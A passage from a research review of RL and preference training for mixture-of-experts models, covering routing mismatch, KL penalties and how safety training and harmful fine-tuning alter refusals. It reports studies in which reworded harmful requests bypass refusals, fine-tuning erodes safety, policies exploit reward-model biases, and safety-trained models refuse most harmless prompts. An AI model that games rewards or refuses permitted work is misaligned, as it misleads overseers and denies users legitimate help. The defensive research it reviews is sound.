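| AIME 2025 | Asynchronous | 50.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 1 update per batch | 61.2 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 73.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 4 updates | 46.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 16 updates | 61.1 | 53.1 | 78.2 | 86.1 |
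| ZebraLogic | Asynchronous | 46.9 | 53.9 | 53.7 | 53.0 |

Drift control added to the gains from TIS in seven of the eight rows, but much of the improvement came from TIS. With 16 updates per batch, TIS raised the AIME 2025 score by 22.9 points and drift control added another 4.3. The comparison with R3 is unfair because R3 ran without TIS. No run discarded a random 8% of answers, so it isn't clear how much the choice of which answers to discard mattered. Like the other remedies, drift control had no comparison with a dense model.

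### When does the mismatch matter?

Reducing the mismatch doesn't always improve training. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems in Relax, an RL system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, and in veRL, each with and without R3. R3 reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% in both systems, yet all four runs followed the same reward curve.

This result suggests that not every routing mismatch damages training. More likely, a small mismatch does little harm, but under some conditions it grows until training breaks down. After 60 steps of one of Ma and colleagues' runs without R3, more than 10% of tokens had probabilities that differed by over a factor of two. For the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figure was about 0.03%. With R3, it stayed below 0.01% throughout training. The mismatch may have stayed small in Relax, in which case replay had no breakdown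 to prevent.

The number of updates per batch clearly affects the risk, and the gap in numerical precision between the engines probably does too. The learning rate and the length of training may also matter, since the collapses in Ma and colleagues' experiments came after 40 to 120 steps. These causes are hard to separate by comparing studies, because the studies differ in most of them at once. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tested R3 in asynchronous training and had its best results with R3 and GSPO combined, but cautions that the experiments don't establish a single causal path.

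Replay slows training only slightly if the software handles the recorded routes efficiently. Training was about 3% slower in Ma and colleagues' test and 1.9% slower in Relax, but 32% slower in veRL as Zhang, Ning and colleagues configured it. A developer could therefore reasonably switch replay on as a precaution, or track the share of tokens with a large mismatch and switch it on when that share starts to rise.

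The evidence that routing causes instability comes mainly from adding replay to an otherwise identical run. This tests the effect of routing better than comparing an MoE model with a dense one, because the model and data stay the same. But it doesn't show that MoE models are less stable overall, because outdated answers and differences between engines can also destabilize dense models. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another RL system, notes that R3 does nothing for a dense model because it has no routes to replay.

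### From checkable answers to learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from maths and coding tasks, where a program can check the answer. The closest example with a learned reward model is DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight MoE model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combined reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences in one stage of GRPO. Rule-based rewards scored the reasoning and tool-use tasks, while a generative reward model scored general tasks against a separate rubric for each prompt.

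During RL training, DeepSeek routed each token through the same experts as in the rollout. Its report calls this step crucial for stable RL on MoE models, but gives no scores for a run without it. The report also doesn't separate general tasks from the rest, so the instability could have come entirely from the maths and coding tasks.

The same mechanism should apply to any MoE policy trained on preferences with PPO or GRPO. The importance ratio doesn't contain the reward, so a change in routing affects the ratio in the same way whether the score comes from a program or a reward model.

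How often this makes preference training collapse is much less certain. The maths runs allowed answers of around 30,000 tokens, while a chat answer may have only a few hundred, which gives routing fewer chances to change. Preference training may also run for fewer steps and use a stronger KL penalty, which would keep the policy closer to the one that wrote the answers.

Learned rewards could also make training less stable. With a checkable reward, a prompt gives GRPO no training signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. A reward model almost always gives slightly different scores, and GRPO standardises them however small the differences are. If half the answers score 0.50 and half score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half were wrong and half were right. More of the updates would reflect noise in the reward, on top of any noise in the importance ratio.

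A collapse may also be harder to notice with a learned reward model than in maths, where developers can see the share of correct answers fall. The reward model might keep giving high scores to a policy whose answers have become worse. Testing this would require training an MoE policy against a learned reward model, with and without replay, and having people or a separate judge rate the answers.

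## Does a KL penalty restrain every architecture in the same way?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy's output distribution moves from the reference model's, and the formula is the same for every architecture that gives each token a probability. The penalty doesn't directly limit changes inside the network, so an MoE model can send most of its tokens to different experts while the KL barely changes, provided the new experts lead to similar outputs.

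How much a given $\beta$ restrains a policy also depends on things other than architecture. In one set of experiments, changing only the size of the reward model shifted the best $\beta$ by up to a factor of ten.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so RL systems estimate it by averaging the log-ratio over answers the policy samples. Individual estimates can be negative. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference model gives each 0.5, the estimate is 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second. The average, weighted by how often the policy samples each token, is 0.19.

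Some systems let the user choose a distance instead of a $\beta$. In the RL4LMs library, Ramamurthy and colleagues adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL near a target:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.2\,e),\qquad e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)$$

If the KL is 10% above the target, $\beta$ rises by 2%, and it never changes by more than 4% at a time.

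### Cheap and expensive changes of expert

Suppose an MoE layer has two experts, and the next token can only be A or B. At first the router sends all 200 tokens of an answer to expert 1, which leads to a probability of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B at every position. Expert 2 would lead to 0.69 and 0.31. If training moves all 200 tokens to expert 2, each one adds

$$0.69\log\frac{0.69}{0.70}+0.31\log\frac{0.31}{0.30}\approx 0.00024$$

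to the KL, or about 0.05 for the whole answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.005, although the routing in this layer has changed completely.

If expert 2 led to probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 instead, moving a single token would add 0.53, about eleven times as much as the 200 harmless moves combined.

Even a large KL penalty wouldn't necessarily restore the old route. The penalty's gradient flows through the expert that now processes the token, so training can reduce the KL by making expert 2 behave more like expert 1.

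Dense models can also change internally without changing their outputs, but in an MoE model a change of expert determines which weights the next update trains. Two experts that behave alike on the training prompts may also behave differently on other prompts, where the KL is not measured. In Instella-MoE, DPO with load balancing changed the top-scoring expert for 54% of tokens even at a $\beta$ of 5.0, fifty times the DPO paper's default.

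### Anchoring the router itself

Developers can constrain the router to limit routing changes. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this. It used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, so the models were not trained to move away from rejected answers.

Their own method, Router Prior Bias (RPB), works like this:

1. Run each training example through a frozen copy of the original model.
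2. Record the average probability that the frozen router gives each expert, separately for the prompt and the answer.
3. Take the logarithm of these averages and subtract the mean over experts, which gives a bias $b_i$ for each expert.
4. During training, add $\beta b_i$ to the current router's raw score for expert $i$ before it selects the top experts.
5. Remove the bias when training ends.

This $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Suppose the frozen router gave one expert an average probability of 4% and another 1%. With $\beta=1$, the bias favours the first expert by $\log 4\approx1.39$. The second expert still ranks higher for any token whose own scores favour it by more than that, which is why Lee and colleagues call the anchor soft.

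Moonlight-16B-A3B, which sends each token to 6 of 64 routed experts, was trained on 20,000 maths examples. Its average score on three maths tests was 45.77 with RPB, 31.91 with a load-balancing loss and 29.44 with neither. On six tests outside maths, the scores were 19.53, 14.97 and 15.65, in the same order. Training on code gave a similar result, with scores of 41.37, 30.73 and 28.34 on coding tests.

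Lee and colleagues also tried anchors that add a penalty to the loss. One penalises changes in the router's weights, another changes in its raw scores, and a third is a KL penalty on the router's distribution over experts. The table shows averages over all nine tests:

| Training method | Maths data | Coding data |
|---|---|---|
| RPB | 28.27 | 39.59 |
| Penalty on router weights | 27.69 | 39.35 |
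| KL penalty on the router's distribution | 27.50 | 39.27 |
| Penalty on the router's raw scores | 27.24 | 39.81 |
| No anchor | 20.25 | 33.34 |
| Load-balancing loss | 20.61 | 33.95 |
| Hard constraint (one run) | 24.08 | 31.54 |

All four soft anchors performed about equally well, so their exact form doesn't seem to matter. The hard constraint did much worse, though on maths it still beat having no anchor. It was unusually severe because, during training, it sent every token of an answer to the same experts, those the frozen router had favoured on average for that answer. Normal routing returned for the tests, so the model also had to use routes it hadn't trained on. The main comparison didn't include an ordinary frozen router, which chooses experts separately for each token.

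It is less clear why the soft anchors helped. After maths training, the model with no anchor still chose 46.9% of the experts that the original model would have chosen for the same tokens. The model with RPB chose 48.5%, a difference of about a tenth of an expert per token. After code training, the two were nearly equal, at 48.2% and 48.1%, yet RPB was 13 points ahead on coding tests. Keeping individual tokens on their old routes can't explain gains this large.

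RPB did preserve better which experts tend to work together. But the hard constraint preserved these groups slightly better and had lower scores, so Lee and colleagues regard this preservation as a by-product of soft anchoring, not the cause of the gain. They also shuffled the biases among experts in the same group, which replaced 46% of the experts that the bias favoured most on the maths data but lowered the average score by only a point.

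Some of the gain may have come from answering in the right format. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, the maths-trained model scored 9.3 without an anchor and 11.4 with RPB, while random guessing would score 25. Scores that far below chance suggest that the grading program couldn't find an answer in many of the responses. There is also some doubt about the baseline, because the listed settings show that bias adjustment was off in the RPB runs but not whether it was off in the runs without an anchor.

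The advantage over training without an anchor mostly disappeared in other settings. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, RPB scored 57.58 after maths training and plain fine-tuning scored 56.96, a difference within the variation between runs. After training on code, plain fine-tuning scored higher, at 64.10 against 63.13. When Lee and colleagues trained Moonlight on a different maths dataset with about 94,000 examples, RPB led by only about a point, at 41.40 against 40.44, while the load-balancing loss scored only 31.20. The evidence against load balancing is therefore stronger than the evidence for anchors, although on Moonlight's original data load balancing was no worse overall than plain fine-tuning.

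An anchor may matter less in preference training, where learning rates are often lower. Lee and colleagues started at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 125 times the peak rate in Instella-MoE's DPO run. A developer could add a KL penalty on the router to DPO or PPO, alongside the usual one on outputs. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and routing but not output KL, so their results don't show how closely changes in routing track changes in outputs.

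### How much optimisation can a reward model take?

One purpose of the KL penalty is to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised GPT-3 policies against these smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

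The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With made-up values of $a=3$ and $b=1$, the best KL is about 55. If $b$ rises to 1.2, the best KL is only about 20. In these experiments, $b$ varied with the size of the reward model while $a$ barely changed. A KL limit that is safe with one reward model can therefore be far too loose with another, even for the same policy.

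Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. This is weak evidence that the position of the peak depends more on the reward model than on the policy, because it comes from just two sizes of one decoder-only family.

Gao and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not its gold score at a given KL. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. A theoretical paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), describes their study as its closest experimental precedent.

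*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related losses when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Smaller policies, and those with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

### Sweeps of KL strength on T5 and other models

For encoder-decoder models, the most useful evidence comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* They trained T5-large to summarise Reddit posts and PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, to answer as a helpful assistant. The reward models were T5 models with 220 million (base), 770 million (large) and 3 billion (XL) parameters. A still larger T5 reward model scored the results:

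| KL strength | T5-large policy, base reward model | Large | XL | PaLM-2-XXS policy, base reward model | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.30 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | – | – | – | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 | – | – | – |
| 0.025 | – | – | – | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |
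| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 | – | – | 2.25 |

With the smallest reward model, T5-large and PaLM-2-XXS both did best at a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and got worse as the penalty weakened further. With the largest reward model, the best tested strengths were 0.01 for T5-large and 0.025 for PaLM-2-XXS. The best strength therefore changed by a factor of four to ten between reward models, and by a factor of at most 2.5 between policies.

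The T5 and PaLM 2 policies had different tasks, and Google has withheld details of PaLM 2's architecture, so this isn't a comparison of architectures. Still, T5 showed the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in decoder-only models.

A KL penalty also allows errors that require little drift. In the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data contained a list. Training at a KL strength of 0.05 raised the share to roughly half, even when the reward was the average of five reward models, all of which shared the same bias towards lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formally explains why averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones.

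Ramamurthy and colleagues varied the KL target on GPT-2, which they trained to continue film reviews positively. With a target of 0.02, the sentiment score was 0.546 and perplexity was 33.1. With no KL limit, sentiment rose to 0.838, but perplexity rose to 41.9 and the model wrote phrases like "I highly recommend this movie" whatever the review was about. Human raters also found the model trained without the limit more positive and less coherent.

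Their T5 models had much looser KL targets, of 1.0 or 2.0, on a task that required writing a sentence with a given set of words. This doesn't show that T5 can safely drift further, because the tasks and answer lengths also differed. The choice of reference model mattered a great deal in the T5 runs. When the reference was T5 without supervised training on the task, the policy learned to repeat the input words. Starting from a supervised model and using it as the reference solved the problem.

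None of these studies gives a curve for a policy known to be an MoE model. To find out whether routing moves the peak, researchers could repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment on a dense and an MoE policy with the same reward models, and record routing changes along with KL. If the MoE policy's gold score peaked at a lower KL, a third run with fixed routes could show whether the routing changes were responsible.

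### KL and forgetting

People also use KL as a warning sign that a model is losing abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on the KL from the original model, measured on the new task, and not on whether the training was supervised or reinforcement learning. According to the paper, models trained with reinforcement learning forget less because they learn from their own answers and so tend to stay close to the original model. The experiments covered moderate-sized language models and toy models.

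*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser connection between KL and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation.

That comparison also measures KL in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It averages over the original model's distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas the penalty averages over the policy's. The difference matters when a policy stops doing something it used to do. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and training changes them to 0.9999 and 0.0001. The penalty's version of the KL is 0.69 and can't exceed $\log 2$, however rare the second answer becomes. The comparison's version is 3.9 and has no upper limit.

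In an MoE model, forgetting could also happen when training changes experts that other tasks rely on, or routes those tasks' tokens to different experts. KL measured only on the new task could miss both changes. A study that measured output KL and routing changes on old and new tasks would show which best predicts forgetting.

### Does one value of β mean the same thing everywhere?

In theory, $\beta$ has the same meaning in every architecture, which is how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of KL. But the effect of a particular value depends on the scale of the reward. If one reward model's scores are always twice another's, $\beta$ has to double to give the same optimum.

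Papers also use $\beta$ for different penalties. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO baseline sets $\beta$ to 0.04, but it penalises distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. This slows each update without tying the policy to its starting point. Removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards came only at the end of an answer.

Some systems are trained without a KL penalty towards the reference model. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for translation, removing the penalty let answers grow longer but had little effect on the gains in translation quality. Zheng, Lin and colleagues also left it out of the objective for their stable runs on an MoE model. The penalty is evidently not necessary to keep an MoE model from collapsing, though without it the model can drift more easily from the SFT model.

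To compare architectures fairly, researchers should train each one at several values of $\beta$ and compare quality at equal KL. Even at equal KL, the policies may have changed by different amounts. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy's KL can increase without affecting the reward, and that a small change of the right kind can alter behaviour a lot. For example, choosing the best of 16 answers has a KL of only about 1.8, and reinforcement learning needed much more KL than this kind of selection for the same improvement.

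Anyone training an MoE model on preferences should therefore log more than the average output KL:

- **The largest KL values for single tokens.** A change of expert that adds 0.53 to one token raises the average over a 200-token answer by less than 0.003.
- **Expert choices on a fixed set of texts.** Running the same texts through the reference model and the policy ensures that any difference in routing comes from training and not from new wording. Lee and colleagues used about 5,000 tokens per subject.
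- **The mismatch between the sampling and training software**, and the entropy of the policy's predictions. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tracked both. A sharp rise in the mismatch often accompanies a collapse, and entropy dropped sharply in one of their runs that collapsed.
- **Answer length, formatting and scores from an independent judge.** These can reveal over-optimisation while the reward is still rising.

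Tracking the share of tokens that each expert receives isn't a good substitute for tracking individual routing choices. In Lee and colleagues' maths runs, these shares moved about equally far from the original model's with RPB, with load balancing and with neither, although the runs' scores differed by up to 16 points.

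## Where does safety training take hold in a mixture-of-experts model?

Safety training can make an MoE model refuse harmful requests by changing what its experts compute or by sending those requests to different experts. In OLMoE, both seem to happen. After ordinary safety training, the model gave harmless responses to almost every harmful request in a test. When researchers made it process the same requests using its routes from before safety training, the rate of harmless responses fell to between 54% and 61%, still higher than before the training.

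If a model's refusals depend on its routing, later fine-tuning could weaken those refusals just by changing the routing. But the OLMoE result comes from supervised training on refusals, not DPO or RLHF. The safety-trained model also refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

### Restoring the old routes

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained all of OLMoE's parameters so that the model would refuse harmful requests reworded to get past refusals. They recorded which experts the original model used while reading each request and made the trained model use the same ones, but let the router choose freely while the model wrote its answer.

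They compared this ordinary training with their own method, which targets particular experts:

1. Collect pairs of requests with the same harmful purpose, one that the model refuses and one that it answers.
2. Find the experts that the model uses more for the answered version, and select the top 10 to 15%.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the answered version more like the refused one.

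The method repeats all four steps several times. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless, for three styles of rewording:

| Style | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary, old routes restored | Targeted training | Targeted, old routes restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

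Liang and colleagues call the first result an *alignment shortcut*, meaning that training lowers the loss partly by rerouting harmful requests and leaves some of the experts that answered them uncorrected. They found a similar drop of about 0.4 in Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer.

With the old routes, 27% of the safety gain from ordinary training survived for style A, 49% for B and 41% for C. For style B, ordinary training raised harmlessness by 0.90, and a gain of 0.44 remained. Liang and colleagues accept that ordinary training partly repaired the experts.

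### Why the drop is hard to interpret

Restoring the old routes pairs them with the updated experts, a combination that neither model normally uses. The router and experts adjust to each other during training, so the old routes can send tokens to experts that no longer suit them. Some of the drop could come from this mismatch. Running harmless prompts through the same test would show how much the mismatch disrupts the model in general, but Liang and colleagues tested only harmful ones.

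The targeted method had also barely changed the routes, so this test could undo less of its effect. Ordinary training moved the distribution of tokens over experts five to nine times as far from the original as the targeted method did, measured by KL divergence.

After ordinary training, the model used the experts that Liang and colleagues consider unsafe only 15 to 18% less often than the original model did. A change that small doesn't obviously explain a drop of 0.4 in harmlessness, so other routing changes, or the mismatch, probably contributed.

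The ordinary training was also unusually damaging. This table shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that the models refused, across separate training runs on the three styles:

| Training | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| All parameters | 0.72–1.00 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Randomly chosen experts | 0.34–0.93 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Targeted experts | 0.12–0.24 | 0.09–0.16 |

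OLMoE's score on the GSM8K maths test fell from 0.62 to between 0.01 and 0.37 after ordinary training. A model that refuses nearly everything can score 1.00 for harmlessness without recognising harmful requests. Its routing may be a poor guide to a model trained on a careful mix of refusals and helpful answers.

Preference training could also change routes less than the training Liang and colleagues used. They trained on refusals with an ordinary supervised loss and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for the experts. That rate is over 600 times the peak rate in Instella-MoE's DPO run, which left most routes unchanged once load balancing was off. Liang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models at the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

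### Do particular experts hold the safety?

Two further tests on OLMoE checked whether the selected experts were responsible for the improvement. Resetting them to their original weights after targeted training lowered harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74, with no change to the router.

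The copying test is good evidence that changes in a limited set of experts can produce most of the gain. The reset test is less informative than it looks, because targeted training on any one style selected only 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. About three quarters of a random selection would therefore never have changed, and resetting those experts would have no effect.

Training randomly chosen experts is a better control for whether the selection matters. On OLMoE, this also brought harmlessness to 1.00 on the style used in training, so many different sets of experts can evidently learn to refuse. Liang and colleagues interpret this as another case of the shortcut, but they don't report what happens to the randomly trained model when its old routing is restored. The clearer benefit of their selection is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

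However, after targeted training on style A alone, OLMoE's harmlessness was only 0.18 on style B and 0.20 on style C, close to the original model's scores. Training on all three styles together raised every score to at least 0.98, and the model refused 24% of harmless prompts.

When Liang and colleagues skipped the expert training and only taught OLMoE's router to route reworded requests like the refused versions, the model's harmlessness was 0.18 on style A and 0.08 on style B, no better than before training. The router had no refusals to learn from in this run, so the result doesn't rule out a shortcut in ordinary training. But it suggests that imitating the routes of refused requests isn't enough to produce refusals.

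### Safety routing drift

In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (September 2025), Kim, Song and colleagues studied how a model that already refuses harmful requests loses its safety during later fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning changes how the model routes harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless.

Both papers use the term "safety-critical experts", but with nearly opposite meanings. Kim and colleagues mean the experts that harmful requests reach in a model that refuses them, while Liang and colleagues mean the experts that the model uses more when it fails to refuse. Keeping requests on their old routes is therefore protective in Kim and colleagues' account, but in Liang and colleagues' account it can let requests reach uncorrected experts. The two accounts are consistent if the original model refuses plain harmful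 requests but answers reworded ones.

*Safety routing drift* is the KL divergence between the router's distribution over experts in the aligned model and in the fine-tuned one, measured at the last token of a harmful request:

$$d(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

If a router assigned three experts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 afterwards, the drift would be about 0.18.

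Kim and colleagues tracked this drift in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Fine-tuning on 5,500 general instructions increased both the drift and the share of unsafe answers, and adding harmful examples to the data increased both much more. Drift and the share of unsafe answers were strongly correlated during training, but this alone doesn't show that drift caused the loss of safety, because both tend to grow with the number of training steps.

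Their defence, SafeMoE, provides a more direct test. It adds a penalty on the drift, averaged over layers and over a set of harmful requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{route}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(r^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{aligned}}(x)/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(r^{(\ell)}(x)/\tau)\big)$$

Here $r^{(\ell)}$ stands for the router's raw scores in layer $\ell$. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 gives more weight to the highest-ranked experts. With $\tau=0.5$, the shift in the three-expert example counts as 0.48 instead of 0.18. By default, the method uses 100 harmful requests and lowers the penalty once per pass through the training data, which makes training only about 2% slower.

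The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, before and after fine-tuning on data that contained harmful examples. The first three models also trained on a summarisation task, and the other five on harmful examples alone:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
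| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

Most of these runs used LoRA, but SafeMoE also worked when Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights. With SafeMoE, 2% of answers were unsafe, compared with 58% without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to the safety of MoE models, since the experts were free to change.

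The results are impressive, but the penalty may preserve more than the routing. A router computes its scores from the hidden state it receives, so keeping 64 scores per layer unchanged also limits how the model's internal representation of a harmful request can change. A similar penalty on hidden states might protect a dense model too. Without testing that, we can't tell how much of the protection comes from choosing the same experts.

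In experiments by Liang and colleagues, SafeMoE, used as a baseline, raised OLMoE's harmlessness only from 0.47 to 0.53 on style A, from 0.10 to 0.18 on B and from 0.24 to 0.30 on C. This isn't a fair test of its original purpose, because Kim and colleagues designed it to preserve existing refusals. Holding the routes in place can't add refusals that the original model lacked.

The studies also point to different layers. Kim and colleagues found the largest drift in OLMoE's upper layers, and protecting only the upper half worked about as well as protecting all 16 layers. Of the experts Liang and colleagues selected, 86 to 96% were in the first four layers. But when they averaged expert use over all batches before selecting, the selected experts were spread almost evenly through the network, so the concentration in early layers reflects variation between batches.

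*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports that experts that stand out in routing statistics don't reliably match where the refusal signal lies, and that the signal is spread unevenly over the network. The evidence therefore doesn't support locating safety in a few experts.

### Running fewer experts

Refusals can weaken without further training. To save time, developers sometimes run an MoE model with fewer experts per token than it used in training. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine aligned models with about two thirds of their usual experts per token.

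On harmful requests with added text discouraging refusal, the share of harmful answers rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It fell by 5.3 points in Moonlight and 4.2 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and didn't change significantly in the other four models. In the three models that became less safe, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by less than two points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

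In these three models, dropping an expert also reduces the total weight of the routed experts' output, so a fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the missing experts were responsible for them. If four experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, removing the last one lowers the total from 0.75 to 0.65. Some other models rescale the remaining weights to keep the total constant.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effects of removing experts and reducing their total weight separately. Running every expert with reduced weights increased harmful answers in all three models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased harmful answers only in Qwen1.5-MoE. For OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the overall strength of the routed experts' output therefore seems to matter more than the loss of particular experts.

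Most of the increase in harmful answers came from using fewer experts while the model processed the prompt and generated its first few tokens. Using all experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that, brought the rate of harmful answers to within 1.3 points of the original in all three models. This fits the restoration experiment, in which changing the routes only while the model processed the prompt had a large effect on the answer. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, however, whose refusals weakened only when more experts were removed, the first token didn't account for the increase.

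### Training only the shared experts

In models with shared experts, which are always active, safety training could target those experts without having to account for routing. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) tried this with DPO in *SEAL*, which makes their study more relevant to preference training than the supervised experiments.

They added LoRA modules to the shared experts and froze everything else, including the router and the routed experts. They then trained the modules with DPO, using $\beta = 0.1$ and 41,251 preference pairs, each with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. The reference model was the same model with the modules switched off. The trainable parameters made up 0.06% to 0.25% of each model.

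The first four columns of numbers show the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with, and the last shows the change in its average score on five capability benchmarks:

| Model | Plain requests, original | Plain requests, SEAL | Reworded requests, original | Reworded requests, SEAL | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 15.6 | 66.4 | 57.5 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 46.8 | −0.5 |
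| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 33.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 31.9 | 24.0 | −0.4 |

DPO on a tiny part of an MoE model can greatly reduce compliance with plain harmful requests, though the models still complied with 24 to 58% of the reworded ones. After further fine-tuning on harmful examples, the SEAL models complied with 47 to 87% of harmful requests, compared with 53 to 94% for the originals. The capability benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests, which were the main side effect in Liang and colleagues' ordinary training.

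On Qwen1.5-MoE, Meng and colleagues compared shared and routed experts using a variant called SEAL++. It discourages changes to neurons that already respond to harmful content, and performed about as well as plain SEAL overall:

| Experts trained with DPO | Compliance with plain harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Three routed experts, with about as many trainable parameters as the shared expert | 22.2 |
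| Ten routed experts | 18.8 |
| Shared expert | 13.1 |
| Shared expert and three routed experts | 8.2 |

The shared expert's advantage probably comes from processing every token. If Qwen1.5-MoE spread its tokens evenly, each of its 60 routed experts would process only about 7% of them, because the router picks four per token. A routed expert therefore has fewer chances to learn from the preference pairs and to influence an answer. Neurons that respond to harmful content were somewhat less common in the shared experts of all four models, so the comparison doesn't show that safety was stored there to begin with.

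Training the shared and routed experts together worked best against plain requests, which suggests that training shared experts alone gives up some safety. The risk is visible in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose shared expert is only about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5-MoE's. When Meng and colleagues disabled part of its routed experts in a stress test, the SEAL model complied with 13.2% of plain harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for the original. SEAL made the intact model safer but more dependent on the parts it hadn't trained.

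### Comparing dense and MoE models

None of these experiments trained a dense model alongside the MoE models. *MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at such a comparison, paired small MoE models with dense ones that use a similar number of parameters per token, such as MoLM-350M with Pythia-410M and LLaMA-MoE-3B with OpenLLaMA-3B. All the models were trained on the same 50,000 or so general instructions, with the safety-related examples removed.

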